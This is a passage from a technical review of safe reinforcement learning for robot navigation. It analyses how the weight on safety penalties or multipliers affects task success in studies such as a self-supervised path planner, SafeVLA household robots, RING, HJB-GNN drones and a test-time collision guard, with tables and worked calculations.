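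Even a complete return curve would not show how the weight affects success. PointCircle1 has no destination, so it has no success rate. In PointGoal1, a careful robot that takes twice as long per goal reaches half as many before time runs out, so its return drops sharply. But if each episode had one goal and enough time to reach it, that robot would succeed as often as the faster one.

How closely return tracks success also depends on the reward. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) used a Safety Gym task with a reward of 1.0 for reaching the goal and only 0.01 for each unit of distance gained on the way, so a large fall in return would mostly mean that the robot reached the goal less often. When the reward depends more on speed, as in the corner example, return can fall while success rises. The declines in return on Safety Gymnasium are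 therefore compatible with the peaks in success that some navigation sweeps have found.

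## Navigation sweeps in which success rises and then collapses

In two studies from 2026, success peaks at an intermediate weight. In the first, a neural network plans a car's path around obstacles, and success climbs slowly as the weight on the safety terms increases, then drops to zero. In the second, a simulated robot searches a building for the place shown in a photograph, and success is highest under a light penalty for wandering and much lower under the heaviest penalties. The rise is small in both studies, and only the first penalised anything related to safety.

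### A planner that stops short of the goal

Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection*, trained a network to plan a car's route across a 40-by-20-metre area with eight random obstacles. They used self-supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The network outputs the whole path at once as a series of waypoints, and a formula called the loss scores it. The training algorithm can calculate directly from this formula how to move each waypoint to improve the score. The car never drives during training, so there is no trial and error or exploration.

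The loss in the first stage of training is

L_pot + L_slack + λL_soft

and lower is better. L_pot is the task term. For each scene, a search algorithm finds a route to the goal, and the researchers build a map around it whose values grow with the remaining distance. L_pot averages the map's values at the waypoints, with an extra pull towards the lowest point nearby, so reducing it draws the path towards the goal. L_soft adds up three penalties, which apply when the car comes too close to an obstacle, when it turns more sharply than its steering allows and when two neighbouring waypoints lie too far apart. L_slack trains some additional outputs that the second stage needs.

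The weight λ multiplies the steering and spacing penalties as well as the obstacle-avoidance term. L_pot also discourages collisions by itself, because the map has very high values inside obstacles.

Wang and colleagues trained the network at five weights. In the last column, 1 means that every turn was within the car's steering limit.

| Weight λ | Success rate | Path length | Final distance from goal | Steering compliance |
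|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.82% | 33.18 m | 1.03 m | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 50.04% | 33.34 m | 1.06 m | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 52.22% | 33.36 m | 1.02 m | 0.997 |
| 1.2 | 55.22% | 33.31 m | 0.88 m | 0.998 |
| 1.5 | 0.00% | 13.61 m | 18.92 m | 0.783 |

A path succeeds if it ends within 1.0 m of the goal without a collision. The study did not measure collisions separately, so the rise in success from 48.82% to 55.22% could come from fewer collisions, fewer paths that just miss the goal, or both. Between weights of 0.5 and 1.0, success rose by 3.4 points while the final distance hardly changed, which suggests fewer collisions. Between 1.0 and 1.2, success rose by another 3 points, but the average final distance also fell from just above the 1.0 m threshold to below it, so ending closer to the goal probably contributed.

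The table has no row for λ = 0, so it shows that a weight of 1.2 worked better than 0.5, but not that any of these weights worked better than no penalty. The closest evidence in the paper comes from networks that learned by imitating a conventional planner. Their success rate was 12.40% without the soft penalties and 54.30% with them. The average final distance from the goal also grew, from 0.57 m to 1.25 m, so most of the gain in success probably came from avoiding obstacles.

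Wang and colleagues tested on 20,000 scenes, so the standard error from the choice of scenes is at most about 0.35 points. They don't report how many seeds they used, so the variation between training runs is unknown. If four weights were equally good, their measured success rates would still rise with the weight by chance 1 time in 24, so the rise is plausible but not certain.

### Why success drops to zero

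The average path at λ = 1.5 is 13.61 m long and ends 18.92 m from the goal. These distances add up to 32.5 m, about the length of a complete path, so the car heads roughly toward the goal but stops about two-fifths of the way there.

Wang and colleagues explain that the heavy penalty repels the path so strongly that it gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the solution worse even though a very different one would be better. At the front edge of an obstacle, for example, the map pulls a waypoint forwards and the penalty pushes it back. If the pull is stronger, training moves the waypoint into the obstacle and possibly out the other side. Otherwise, the waypoint stays in front, and the spacing penalty holds back the waypoints after it. A small increase in λ can change the outcome.

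Another of their experiments supports this account. When they replaced the map with the straight-line distance to the goal, which doesn't account for obstacles, success was also 0%. The average path was 12.98 m long and ended 21.95 m from the goal. Poorer guidance thus had nearly the same effect as a heavier penalty, as expected if the outcome depends on the balance between them.

In the first section's cluttered room, standing still became the best option once the penalty was heavy enough, but a rough calculation suggests that stopping short was not the best option here. If the map's values are distances in metres and the waypoints are evenly spaced, the average value along a path from the λ = 1.2 network is about 17, because the remaining distance falls from 33 m to 1 m. Along a short path from the λ = 1.5 network, the average is about 26. To offset this difference of 9, the short path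 would have to reduce L_soft by 9/1.5, or 6.

The obstacle penalty represents the car as three circles and adds up how far each one intrudes into an obstacle or its safety margin. For L_soft to fall by 6, all three circles would have to intrude by about 2 m at every waypoint of the longer path. But more than half of the longer paths had no collision, and their turns were almost always within the steering limit. The λ = 1.2 network would therefore have scored much better at λ = 1.5 than the network trained at that weight, so the collapse looks like a failure of training. The drop in steering compliance also suggests this, because the heavier weight increased the penalty for sharp turns too.

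A trap in front of an obstacle does not explain why every test scene failed, including any with a clear route. One network plans all the scenes, so if it learns early in training to keep its paths short, it may do so in every scene. A single unlucky training run could also have produced zero success in every scene. The study tested only one weight above the peak and did not repeat any runs, so it cannot show exactly where success collapses. The best weight could lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5.

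The complete system reaches 88.75% because a second stage drops L_soft and adds a layer that corrects each path until it satisfies the constraints or the step limit is reached. The layer needs a roughly workable starting path, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the experiment with straight-line guidance. A first stage trained at λ = 1.5 would presumably give the layer equally unusable starting paths.

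### A penalty for wandering indoors

The second study, *Think before Go* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does use reinforcement learning. It trains a policy to find the place shown in a photograph, using only a camera, in simulated copies of real buildings. The robot can move forwards 0.25 m, turn by 30 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it ends within 1 m of the right place in at most 500 steps. Every 15 steps, a separate vision-and-language model suggests what to do next, such as walking down the hallway.

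Robots in this task often go back and forth between places they have already seen. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty, weighted by λ_w, from the reward. The penalty is the distance travelled plus a small amount for returning to a spot already visited. They first trained the policy without the penalty, because they expected that including it from the start could favor doing nothing. The sweep therefore tested how each weight affected a policy that could already navigate.

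The table lists all eight weights and a penalty-free run taken from another comparison in the same paper. The last column is SPL divided by the success rate, which equals the average ratio of shortest to actual path length in successful episodes.

| Weight λ_w | Success rate | SPL | Directness when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate comparison) | 93.36% | 66.21% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 91.88% | 72.68% | 0.79 |
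| 0.2 | 94.00% | 71.20% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 90.57% | 71.83% | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 88.57% | 72.59% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 89.40% | 73.30% | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 85.05% | 71.91% | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 81.02% | 70.75% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 71.83% | 65.86% | 0.92 |

Success fell by 22 points between weights of 0.2 and 1.0. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a strong penalty suppressing useful backtracking, so the robot does not correct wrong turns. The directness column fits this explanation. At a weight of 1.0, the robot took nearly the shortest path whenever it succeeded, but it failed in 28% of episodes. Part of the increase in directness may come from selection, because when the robot fails on difficult routes, short and simple ones make up a larger share of its successes.

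Under the reward formula in the paper's main text, a forward step straight towards the goal earns 0.25 for progress. The distance penalty removes 0.05 of this at λ_w = 0.2 but all of it at λ_w = 1.0, where a fixed penalty of 0.01 per step makes the total slightly negative. If the robot walks 2 m into the wrong room and 2 m back out, the progress rewards cancel, and the distance penalty is 0.8 at λ_w = 0.2 and 4 at λ_w = 1.0. Reaching the right place earns 5, with another 5 for facing the right way. At λ_w = 1.0, exploring therefore increases the expected reward only if the robot is fairly likely to find the goal.

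The same arithmetic would also increase the incentive to stop early. Li and colleagues did not report how often the robot backtracked at each weight or where its failed episodes ended, so their results can't show whether it failed because it avoided backtracking or because it stopped early.

The evidence for a rise in success is much weaker. The best weight beat the run without a penalty by only 0.64 points. Across the 4,200 episodes of the main test, the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. Success was lower at a weight of 0.1 than at either 0 or 0.2. When the researchers used only one of the penalty's two parts, success also fell, to 91.43% with the distance part and 91.62% with the part that penalizes revisits. Chance also tends to inflate the highest of eight uneven results.

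Li and colleagues averaged their main results over three seeds and report variances below 0.001. If they measured success on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation could still be as high as about 3 percentage points. They don't say how many seeds they used for the sweep.

SPL has a clearer peak. It rose by 7 points between no penalty and a weight of 0.5, then fell back to about its starting level at 1.0. That gain is less surprising, because the penalty applies directly to the extra distance that lowers SPL. The results support a curve that rises and then falls, but not a claim about safety, because the study did not measure collisions and a penalty on distance may even encourage a robot to pass closer to corners.

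### SafeLife: an older sweep without a good weight

In an older set of experiments, none of the weights tested on the safety term taught an agent to navigate safely. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a grid world for studying side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that the task reward ignores. Its cells follow Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so disturbing a single cell can alter a whole region. The benchmark measures side effects separately from reward by comparing the board after the agent acts with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

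*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sweep of side-effect penalties in this world. The article is from Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. In the navigation task, the agent has to find an exit and, according to the company's description of the benchmark, is rewarded only for reaching it. One region contains fragile green patterns, which usually collapse or spread out of control when the agent walks past. Another contains yellow patterns that soon regrow, so a safe agent would go through that region.

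Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects in navigation, but side effects remained substantial at every weight. No agent reliably learned to choose the yellow region. The sweep also varied the discount factor, which mattered much less than the penalty. The article describes no rise in success at moderate weights and doesn't give the number of seeds.

The way the penalty measures harm may explain why no weight worked in navigation. Partnership on AI, the non-profit that released SafeLife, reports that SafeLife's original training penalty applied whenever a cell changed from its starting state, and calls this a poor way to measure side effects. Such a penalty treats a yellow cell that will soon be overwritten the same as a green one that will never recover. It also penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. If the later sweep used the same penalty, a larger weight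 raised the penalty for both routes without helping the agent learn which one was safer.

The sweep produced a sharper curve in another SafeLife task, where the agent removes unwanted patterns. Below about 0.35, the weight made little difference to performance or side effects. Above that, performance dropped quickly, while side effects first increased and then soon fell almost to zero because the agent stopped doing the task. If the penalty and the benchmark measured the same harm, a perfectly trained agent would not get worse on both performance and side effects as the weight rose, so either training was imperfect or the two measures differed.

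### Drones that trade arrivals for safety

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gradual trade-off instead of a collapse. It introduces HJB-GNN, a method for steering groups of drones and other vehicles past obstacles and one another. Training uses known equations of motion and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a condition from control theory that the best possible controller must satisfy, so this is not ordinary reinforcement learning either.

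One of its networks learns a barrier function, which is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. A safety loss penalises the controller if the function's value falls too quickly, meaning that a robot is approaching danger too fast. The weight b_h applies only to this part of the loss. The researchers trained policies on eight robots with b_h at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its default value of 0.01, then tested them on 256 robots at eight times the density.

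The study measured safety and success separately. From the lowest to the highest b_h in the sweep, the safety rate, which is the share of robots that avoided every collision, rose from 94.5% to 98.8%, while the share that reached their goals fell from 98.8% to 91.9%. The evaluations typically average over 32 random sets of starting points and goals, but these are test conditions, not training seeds, and the study does not report how many times each policy was trained.

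The collision and missed-goal rates also put bounds on the safe success rate, the share of robots that reached their goals without a collision. At the smallest weight, 5.5% of robots collided and 1.2% missed their goals, so the safe success rate was between 93.3% and 94.5%. At the largest weight, the same calculation gives between 90.7% and 91.9%. The rate therefore fell by at least 1.4 percentage points from the smallest weight to the largest. It may have peaked at one of the three middle weights, for which the researchers give no separate results.

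Increasing the weight on a task term, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman condition, had the opposite effect. Over the same 16-fold increase, the share of robots that reached their goals rose from 92.8% to 98.6%, while the safety rate fell from 98.6% to 92.2%. Given both sweeps, a real trade-off is more likely than a chance result in one of them.

The path planner went from its best result to complete failure when its weight rose by 25%, whereas HJB-GNN changed by only a few points across a 16-fold range. The HJB-GNN researchers attribute this tolerance to the structure of their method. Its controller calculates a separate multiplier for each robot from its current surroundings, and the multiplier is zero whenever heading for the goal is safe. A larger b_h makes the networks follow the safety condition more strictly, but it does not directly set how hard a robot steers away from obstacles. The tolerance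 may therefore not apply to a policy whose only protection is a fixed penalty. The HJB-GNN trade-off resembles the gradual fall in return on Safety Gymnasium.

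## Household robots: the same safety goal with a fixed penalty and with a multiplier

In an experiment with simulated household robots, a fixed penalty made the robots safer but less successful on two of three tasks. A method with a Lagrange multiplier made them even safer and kept success at least as high as it was without a safety term.

### Five hazards and one cost limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to further train SPOC, a published policy that had learned by imitating expert routes through simulated homes. This vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next action. The robot has a mobile base, an arm and two cameras, and its 20 actions include driving 20 cm, turning and picking something up.

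The Safety-CHORES benchmark has three tasks. In object navigation the robot must find an object, in pick-up it must grasp one already in view, and in fetching it must do both. An episode fails if the robot has not completed the task within 600 steps. The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task, so contact with the furniture does not turn a success into a failure.

The cost covers five kinds of hazard. A corner violation is a collision in a confined spot, where the robot can reach few of the points around it. A blind-spot violation is a collision with something the robot saw earlier but no longer has in view. The robot violates the fragile-collection rule when it disturbs a cluster of loose objects, and the dangerous-equipment rule when it touches an item such as a handsaw or a gas canister. The critical-point rule concerns objects in unstable positions, such as a knife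 balanced on the edge of a table. The simulator identifies these by pushing every object slightly and checking which ones move.

Zhang and colleagues give every violation the same score, whether the robot bumps a wall or knocks down a knife. Each step in contact adds to the total, so a few robots stuck in corners can dominate the average.

Training uses the gradient update from the first section, with λ starting at 0.001 and a step size η of 0.035. For object navigation, the limit on total cost per episode is 2.32, which is 20% of the cost at which training without a safety term had settled.

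### Two baselines, with and without a penalty

The baseline without a safety term is FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same SPOC policy for task success alone. FLaRe-RS (RS for reward shaping) uses the safety costs directly as penalties on the reward. Taken literally, this means a fixed λ of 1, but the published training settings don't include a penalty weight. Both baselines trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA.

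| Task and measure | FLaRe (no safety term) | FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | SafeVLA (multiplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object navigation, success rate | 0.822 | 0.750 | 0.865 |
| Object navigation, cost | 12.356 | 4.755 | 1.854 |
| Fetching, success rate | 0.605 | 0.450 | 0.637 |
| Fetching, cost | 43.364 | 18.19 | 8.084 |

FLaRe and FLaRe-RS compare training without the penalty and with it, at a single weight. The penalty cut the safety cost by about three-fifths in both tasks, but success fell by 7 points in object navigation and by 16 in fetching. SafeVLA cut the cost by more than four-fifths and had the highest success in both tasks.

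In the pick-up task, which requires little travel, SafeVLA succeeded in 92.8% of episodes with a safety cost of 0.372, while FLaRe succeeded in 91.2% with a cost of 7.076. FLaRe-RS had a slightly higher cost than FLaRe, so the fixed penalty did not reduce cost in this task. With perfect training, the penalty could not have raised the cost in the training homes, so the small increase must come from imperfect training, chance, or the unfamiliar test homes.

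Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA increases success by 3.85% and cuts cost by 83.58% relative to FLaRe. Average success over the three tasks is (0.822 + 0.912 + 0.605)/3 = 0.780 for FLaRe and (0.865 + 0.928 + 0.637)/3 = 0.810 for SafeVLA, so the gain is 3 percentage points, or 3.85% of FLaRe's 0.78. The cost reduction is calculated from totals, 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA, and two-thirds of it comes from fetching.

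The test sets contain 200 tasks for object navigation, 171 for pick-up and 172 for fetching, all in homes that the policies had not trained in. SafeVLA completed about nine more tasks than FLaRe in object navigation, three more in pick-up and five or six more in fetching, and these differences could be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. Its lead over FLaRe-RS, 23 tasks in object navigation and 32 in fetching, is much less likely to be due to chance.

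### Why the weight alone cannot explain the gap

SafeVLA had higher success and lower cost than FLaRe-RS on these two tasks. If return is taken to be the success rate, SafeVLA's policy would therefore score higher on J_R − λJ_C at every weight, including the one FLaRe-RS used. FLaRe-RS's training did not find such a policy, though a different fixed weight might have made one easier to find.

FLaRe's result is puzzling in the same way, though less so. FLaRe was trained only for success, yet SafeVLA succeeded slightly more often. If that lead is real, FLaRe's training missed a better policy or SafeVLA's policy worked better in unfamiliar homes. Discounting could also contribute, because it makes an early success worth more than a late one and so favours speed.

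The size of the reward suggests why a fixed penalty is hard to set here. If completing the task earns 1 and each violation subtracts λ, FLaRe's policy in object navigation scores 0.822 − 12.356λ. Above λ = 0.07, this falls below zero, the score of a motionless robot. SafeVLA's policy stays above zero up to λ = 0.47. A penalty that leaves a policy with few violations above zero would therefore push one with many violations towards standing still. Training starts from a policy of the second kind, SPOC, which averages 13.5 violations. Discounting shifts these thresholds somewhat.

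Unlike FLaRe-RS, SafeVLA also estimates separately how each action's reward and cost compare with what the policy normally obtains, then combines the two estimates. *SafeDojo* (2026), another method for training vision-language-action policies safely, also rescales reward and cost separately before combining them with a multiplier. Ordinary reward shaping rescales only the combined value.

Suppose success changes an episode's reward by 1 while the penalty varies by 40 between episodes. If the algorithm combines the two and then rescales the result, success contributes about a fortieth of the learning signal. If it rescales each part before combining them, a weight of 1 makes them count equally. This difference in rescaling could matter as much as whether λ changes during training, and the comparison between SafeVLA and FLaRe-RS does not separate the two effects.

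### Varying the weight, the limit and the training homes

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small sweep in which they replaced the multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The multiplier gave higher success than any fixed weight that kept cost below the limit of 2.32. This comes closer than FLaRe-RS to testing the value of an adjustable weight. But by the calculation above, a motionless robot would outscore even SafeVLA's policy at weights of 1 and 10, which leaves only 0.01 and 0.1 as weights where moving scores better than standing still. The sweep tested nothing between 0.1 and 1, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have matched the multiplier.

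They also varied the cost limit, setting it at 10%, 20% or 50% of FLaRe's cost in object navigation. The table includes FLaRe for comparison.

| Cost limit | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLaRe) | 0.822 | 12.356 |
| 50% | 0.868 | 5.909 |
| 20% | 0.865 | 1.854 |
| 10% | 0.822 | 1.162 |

Success rose and then fell as the limit tightened, but the whole range was only 4.6 points, or about nine tasks. Safety cost clearly fell, dropping by more than two-thirds between the 50% and 20% limits while success stayed the same. Even at the tightest limit, success matched FLaRe's, with less than a tenth of the safety cost.

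Two further experiments replaced the gradient update with other rules for adjusting the multiplier. In object navigation, PID control gave a success rate of 0.859 and a cost of 1.64. The augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty to the usual multiplier term, gave a success rate of 0.849 and a cost of 3.33. Each policy came from its own training run, so the good result in object navigation is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. Results on the other tasks were less consistent. PID control had a success rate of only 0.862 in pick-up, 5 points below FLaRe, while the augmented Lagrangian reached 0.673 in fetching, the best result on that task.

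The training homes mattered at least as much as the update rule. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same constraint in simple one-room scenes that lacked the five hazards, success in object navigation fell from 0.865 to 0.645 and safety cost rose from 1.854 to 5.01, both worse than FLaRe-RS's results. The multiplier can only discourage violations that occur during training, so a robot that meets few hazards there learns little about avoiding them. SafeVLA's advantage over FLaRe-RS is therefore evidence for the multiplier only if both trained in equally hazardous homes.

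The researchers also applied the full method to four other navigation models and compared each with its original version on ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, two collections of simulated homes without the added hazards. Cost fell in all eight comparisons, by between 3.5 and 13.2. Success rose in four and fell in four, with changes between −2.1 and +5.7 points. These results support the claim that the method preserves success, but not that it generally raises it.

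### A light fixed penalty on many robot bodies

A fixed penalty can also leave success almost unchanged if it is small compared with the reward for arriving. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a navigation policy called RING to find objects in simulated homes, using a million generated robot bodies that varied in size, pivot point and camera position. The policy was trained first to imitate expert routes, then with reinforcement learning for 40 million steps.

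The reward gives 10 for finding the object and a small amount for each new approach towards it, and subtracts 0.01 for every step. Eftekhar and colleagues compared this version with one that also subtracts 0.1 for a collision, so they tested the penalty at only one weight. They tested both versions on 2,000 new bodies in 2,000 scenes.

| Measure | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
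| Success rate | 67.62% | 66.33% |
| Success weighted by episode length | 56.24% | 56.87% |
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |

The collision rate must be measured per step, because 53% of the episodes without the penalty contained a collision. The penalty nearly halved that rate and raised the share of collision-free episodes by almost 14 percentage points. Success fell by 1.3 points, about 26 episodes in 2,000, which could be chance. Success weighted by episode length, which resembles SPL but counts steps instead of metres, rose slightly. Divided by the success rate, it was 0.83 without the penalty and 0.86 with it, so the robot wasted a little less time when it succeeded.

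The test does not include the safe success rate, which is the share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions. The other figures hardly constrain this rate, which could be anywhere between 27% and 61% with the penalty.

RING's reward for arriving is 100 times its penalty for a collision, whereas in SafeVLA, at λ = 1, the reward for arriving would equal the penalty for a single violation. Relative to the task reward, RING's penalty may therefore have been a hundred times lighter, so the two experiments are compatible even though SafeVLA's fixed penalty greatly reduced success and RING's reduced it little or not at all.

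RING's baseline training also discouraged collisions. Eftekhar and colleagues explain that a collision leaves the robot where it was and wastes a step, so the reward already discourages it. The expert routes that the policy imitated also kept away from obstacles. The comparison therefore measures what a further penalty adds when training already discourages collisions to some extent. It cannot show how a penalty would affect a policy trained without those influences.

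### Fewer stuck robots

One explanation for SafeVLA's high success is that a robot that avoids tight corners doesn't get trapped in them. Zhang and colleagues broke down the cost by type of hazard for SPOC before any further training, for FLaRe and for SafeVLA.

| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
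| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |

Corners account for 71% of the difference between FLaRe and SafeVLA, and blind spots account for most of the rest. FLaRe's training nearly doubled SPOC's success in object navigation, from 0.430 to 0.822, but did not reduce collisions in corners. FLaRe was safer than SafeVLA around dangerous equipment, though the numbers are very small.

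A separate count of unproductive movements, such as spinning or rocking on the spot, fell from 5.362 for FLaRe to 0.240 for SafeVLA, although training had never penalised them. In a special set of tasks where almost every attempt failed, FLaRe had an average cost of 71.68 and SafeVLA 2.20. FLaRe's robots evidently kept pushing when they could get no further. One video on the *SafeVLA* project page shows an unaligned robot that stays trapped in a narrow hallway on its way to a rolling pin. In another, a robot repeatedly collides with a drawer but still picks up the bowl it came for.

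FLaRe's failed episodes also had significantly higher costs than its successful ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that unsafe behaviour often contributes to failure or coincides with it. But a failed episode can last all 600 steps, which gives the robot more time to collide, so a robot that failed because it could not find the object would also tend to have a high cost. They found no significant correlation between cost and success for SafeVLA, and conclude that safety is largely independent of success. However, SafeVLA had so few violations that a weak link would be hard to detect.

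Fewer trapped robots could plausibly explain SafeVLA's lead over FLaRe in object navigation, since preventing about a quarter of FLaRe's failures would be enough to produce it. But FLaRe-RS also reduced safety cost substantially, and its success rate fell. If its collisions in corners dropped along with the total, the benefit of freeing stuck robots was too small to offset the penalty's other effects on its behaviour. Isolating the effect would require counting, for each method, the episodes that ended with the robot trapped.

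### A policy that already reaches goals

Pretraining is another possible explanation. A robot that begins with random movements may learn to avoid penalties by standing still before it has reached a goal. SPOC already finds the object in 43% of the navigation tasks when reinforcement learning begins, so it can earn the reward for success from the start.

This may explain why neither penalised policy stopped moving altogether, but not why SafeVLA did better than FLaRe-RS, since both started from SPOC. Both versions of RING also imitated experts first. None of these experiments added a safety term to a policy trained from scratch, so the contribution of pretraining remains untested.

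### A weight that relaxes once cost is low

SafeVLA differs most obviously from FLaRe-RS in that its multiplier changes size. With SPOC's initial cost of 13.5 and a limit of 2.32, the first update adds 0.035 × 11.2 = 0.39 to λ. If cost stayed that high, λ would pass 1 after three updates. At SafeVLA's final cost of 1.854, each update lowers λ by only 0.016, so undoing one early increase takes about 24 updates. Under SafeVLA's published settings, object navigation training lasted about 3,700 policy updates. If λ changed once per policy update, it had ample time to fall. The rule sets no minimum or maximum for λ, whereas *ShieldVLA* (2026) bounds its adjustable safety weight.

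Zhang and colleagues report that cost usually fell below the limit within about a million of the 15 million training steps. Success rose fastest during that period, while the multiplier was climbing, and more slowly afterwards. The early gains therefore cannot come from a relaxed weight, and any further training of SPOC might have produced them. The later, slower gains are consistent with a lighter penalty leaving room to improve at the task, but the researchers say only that the multiplier was slow to converge in this phase, without saying that it fell.

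A direct test would retrain from SPOC with λ fixed at the multiplier's final value and everything else in SafeVLA unchanged. If success were equally high, the benefit would come from finding the right weight, not from changing it during training. The sweep of four fixed weights is the closest to this test, but its weights are too far apart to settle the question.

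## When a collision itself prevents success

SafeVLA may have succeeded slightly more often than FLaRe because its robots got trapped less often. More generally, the simplest explanation for safety and success improving together is that collisions cause failures, so a policy that avoids them completes more tasks. This explanation only holds if collisions impede the robot, and in many simulators they don't. Depending on the settings, a robot that hits an object may stop, slide along it or pass through it, or the episode may end. The experiments that isolate the effect of collisions on success mostly change these settings or add software to trained policies, without changing the safety weight.

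### Sliding along a wall or stopping at it

Habitat, a simulator that researchers often use with scans of real buildings, keeps the robot within the floor area where its body fits. If a forward step would take the robot outside that area, Habitat either moves it along the wall so that it keeps part of its progress (sliding) or leaves it where it was (blocking).

Sliding came from video games, where it makes characters easier to steer, and several robot simulators adopted it as their default, according to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020). In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation policies in a laboratory and in a simulated copy of it. With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in the laboratory was only 0.18. Some policies had learned to slide around obstacles on shortcuts that a real robot, which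 stops on contact, could not take. Switching off sliding and changing a few other settings raised the correlation to 0.844. When sliding is on, contact can help the simulated robot succeed, so a collision penalty would discourage a useful move.

Blocking still lowers success when policies are trained under it. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained policies to find the place shown in a photograph, using the same collision rule in training and testing. One policy succeeded in 83.6% of episodes under sliding and 31.7% under blocking. Another, whose image-processing network had been pretrained to estimate the relative positions of two camera views, dropped only from 90.5% to 81.7%. The reward contained no collision penalty, so these drops show the effect of the rule, not of a safety weight. Monaci and colleagues observed that a blocked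 robot often gets stuck and typically has to turn to recover.

Pham and colleagues tested their six trained policies under both the sliding and blocking rules, on 1,839 routes through unfamiliar buildings. Each policy follows a written instruction and must stop within 3 m of the goal. Under sliding, 38.5–56.8% of successes involved contact. Switching to blocking cut the success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. The share of episodes in which the robot got stuck, defined as taking at least five forward steps in a row without moving, rose from 4–6% to 43–71%.

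Between 44% and 91% of the successes that involved contact under sliding became failures under blocking. So did 11–42% of the successes without contact, even though an episode without contact should run the same way under both rules. Contacts too slight to register or small random differences between runs may explain this, so blocking may not have caused every lost success.

### A guard that frees stuck robots

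A cleaner test would remove the contact and change nothing else. The collision guard that Pham and colleagues built comes close. This software sits between a finished policy and the simulator, leaves the policy's network unchanged and checks only forward steps. It has two grounds for refusing one:

- **Stall veto:** if a forward step moved the robot by less than 1 cm, the guard stores that position and heading and refuses the same step from then on.
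- **Depth veto:** the guard refuses a step if depth images show that it would leave less than 5 cm between the robot and an obstacle.

After a veto, the guard normally turns the robot to the nearest clear heading, drives it forwards one step and returns control to the policy. If the guard finds no clear heading, it turns the robot towards the most open space without driving forwards. A limit on the number of depth vetoes keeps the guard from trapping the robot.

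The table gives success rates with and without the guard. Pham and colleagues did not test the guard on the sixth policy, and they tested it on OmniNav only under blocking.

| Policy | Sliding | Sliding, with guard | Blocking | Blocking, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 63.8% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 56.3% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | not tested | 31.4% | 60.7% |
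| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 56.7% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 29.6% | 12.1% | 24.7% |

Under blocking, the guard raised success by 6.9–29.3 points, recovering 49–81% of what each policy had lost. Under sliding, it removed 58–88% of the steps with contact, but success changed by less than a point. If the guard had improved navigation in some other way, such as by turning the robot towards more open space, success should have risen under sliding too. For four of the five policies, at least 93% of the net gain under blocking came from episodes in which the robot had been stuck without the guard. For StreamVLN, the figure was 79%, and most of the rest came from episodes that had run out of time.

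Pham and colleagues then tested each veto separately on ETP-R1 under blocking. In the last row, the guard used the simulator's floor map instead of the two vetoes, so it could identify exactly which steps would collide.

| Version of the guard | Success rate | Safe success rate | Steps with contact per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Stall veto only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
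| Depth veto only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Both vetoes | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Exact floor map | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

The stall veto alone produced the whole gain in success, but it could not make more episodes free of contact because it acts only after the robot has hit something. The depth veto produced the whole gain in safe success but added only 2.4 points to the success rate. Collisions reduced success mostly through repeated pushing against the same obstacle, and much less through the first touch. With the exact map, success came within 2 points of its level under sliding, so contact accounts for most of the drop in ETP-R1's success rate under blocking.

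A safety term keeps penalising a robot that stays against a wall only if it counts each step in contact rather than each separate collision.

The guard is applied at test time, so its results support the causal explanation but do not test any penalty weight used in training. With a penalty, the policy has to learn to keep away from walls or to move off them, and its behaviour elsewhere may also change. In RING's simulator, a collision also leaves the robot where it was, but the light penalty nearly halved the collision rate without raising success. Perhaps most of the collisions it prevented were brief bumps that used up one step each and did not trap the robot.

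Even when collisions cause failures, penalizing them does not necessarily raise the success rate. A stuck robot misses the reward for arriving, so the task reward already discourages getting stuck. Adding a penalty can help only for one of the reasons given earlier, such as when training on the task reward alone did not produce a policy that avoids getting stuck.

### An arm that passes through obstacles

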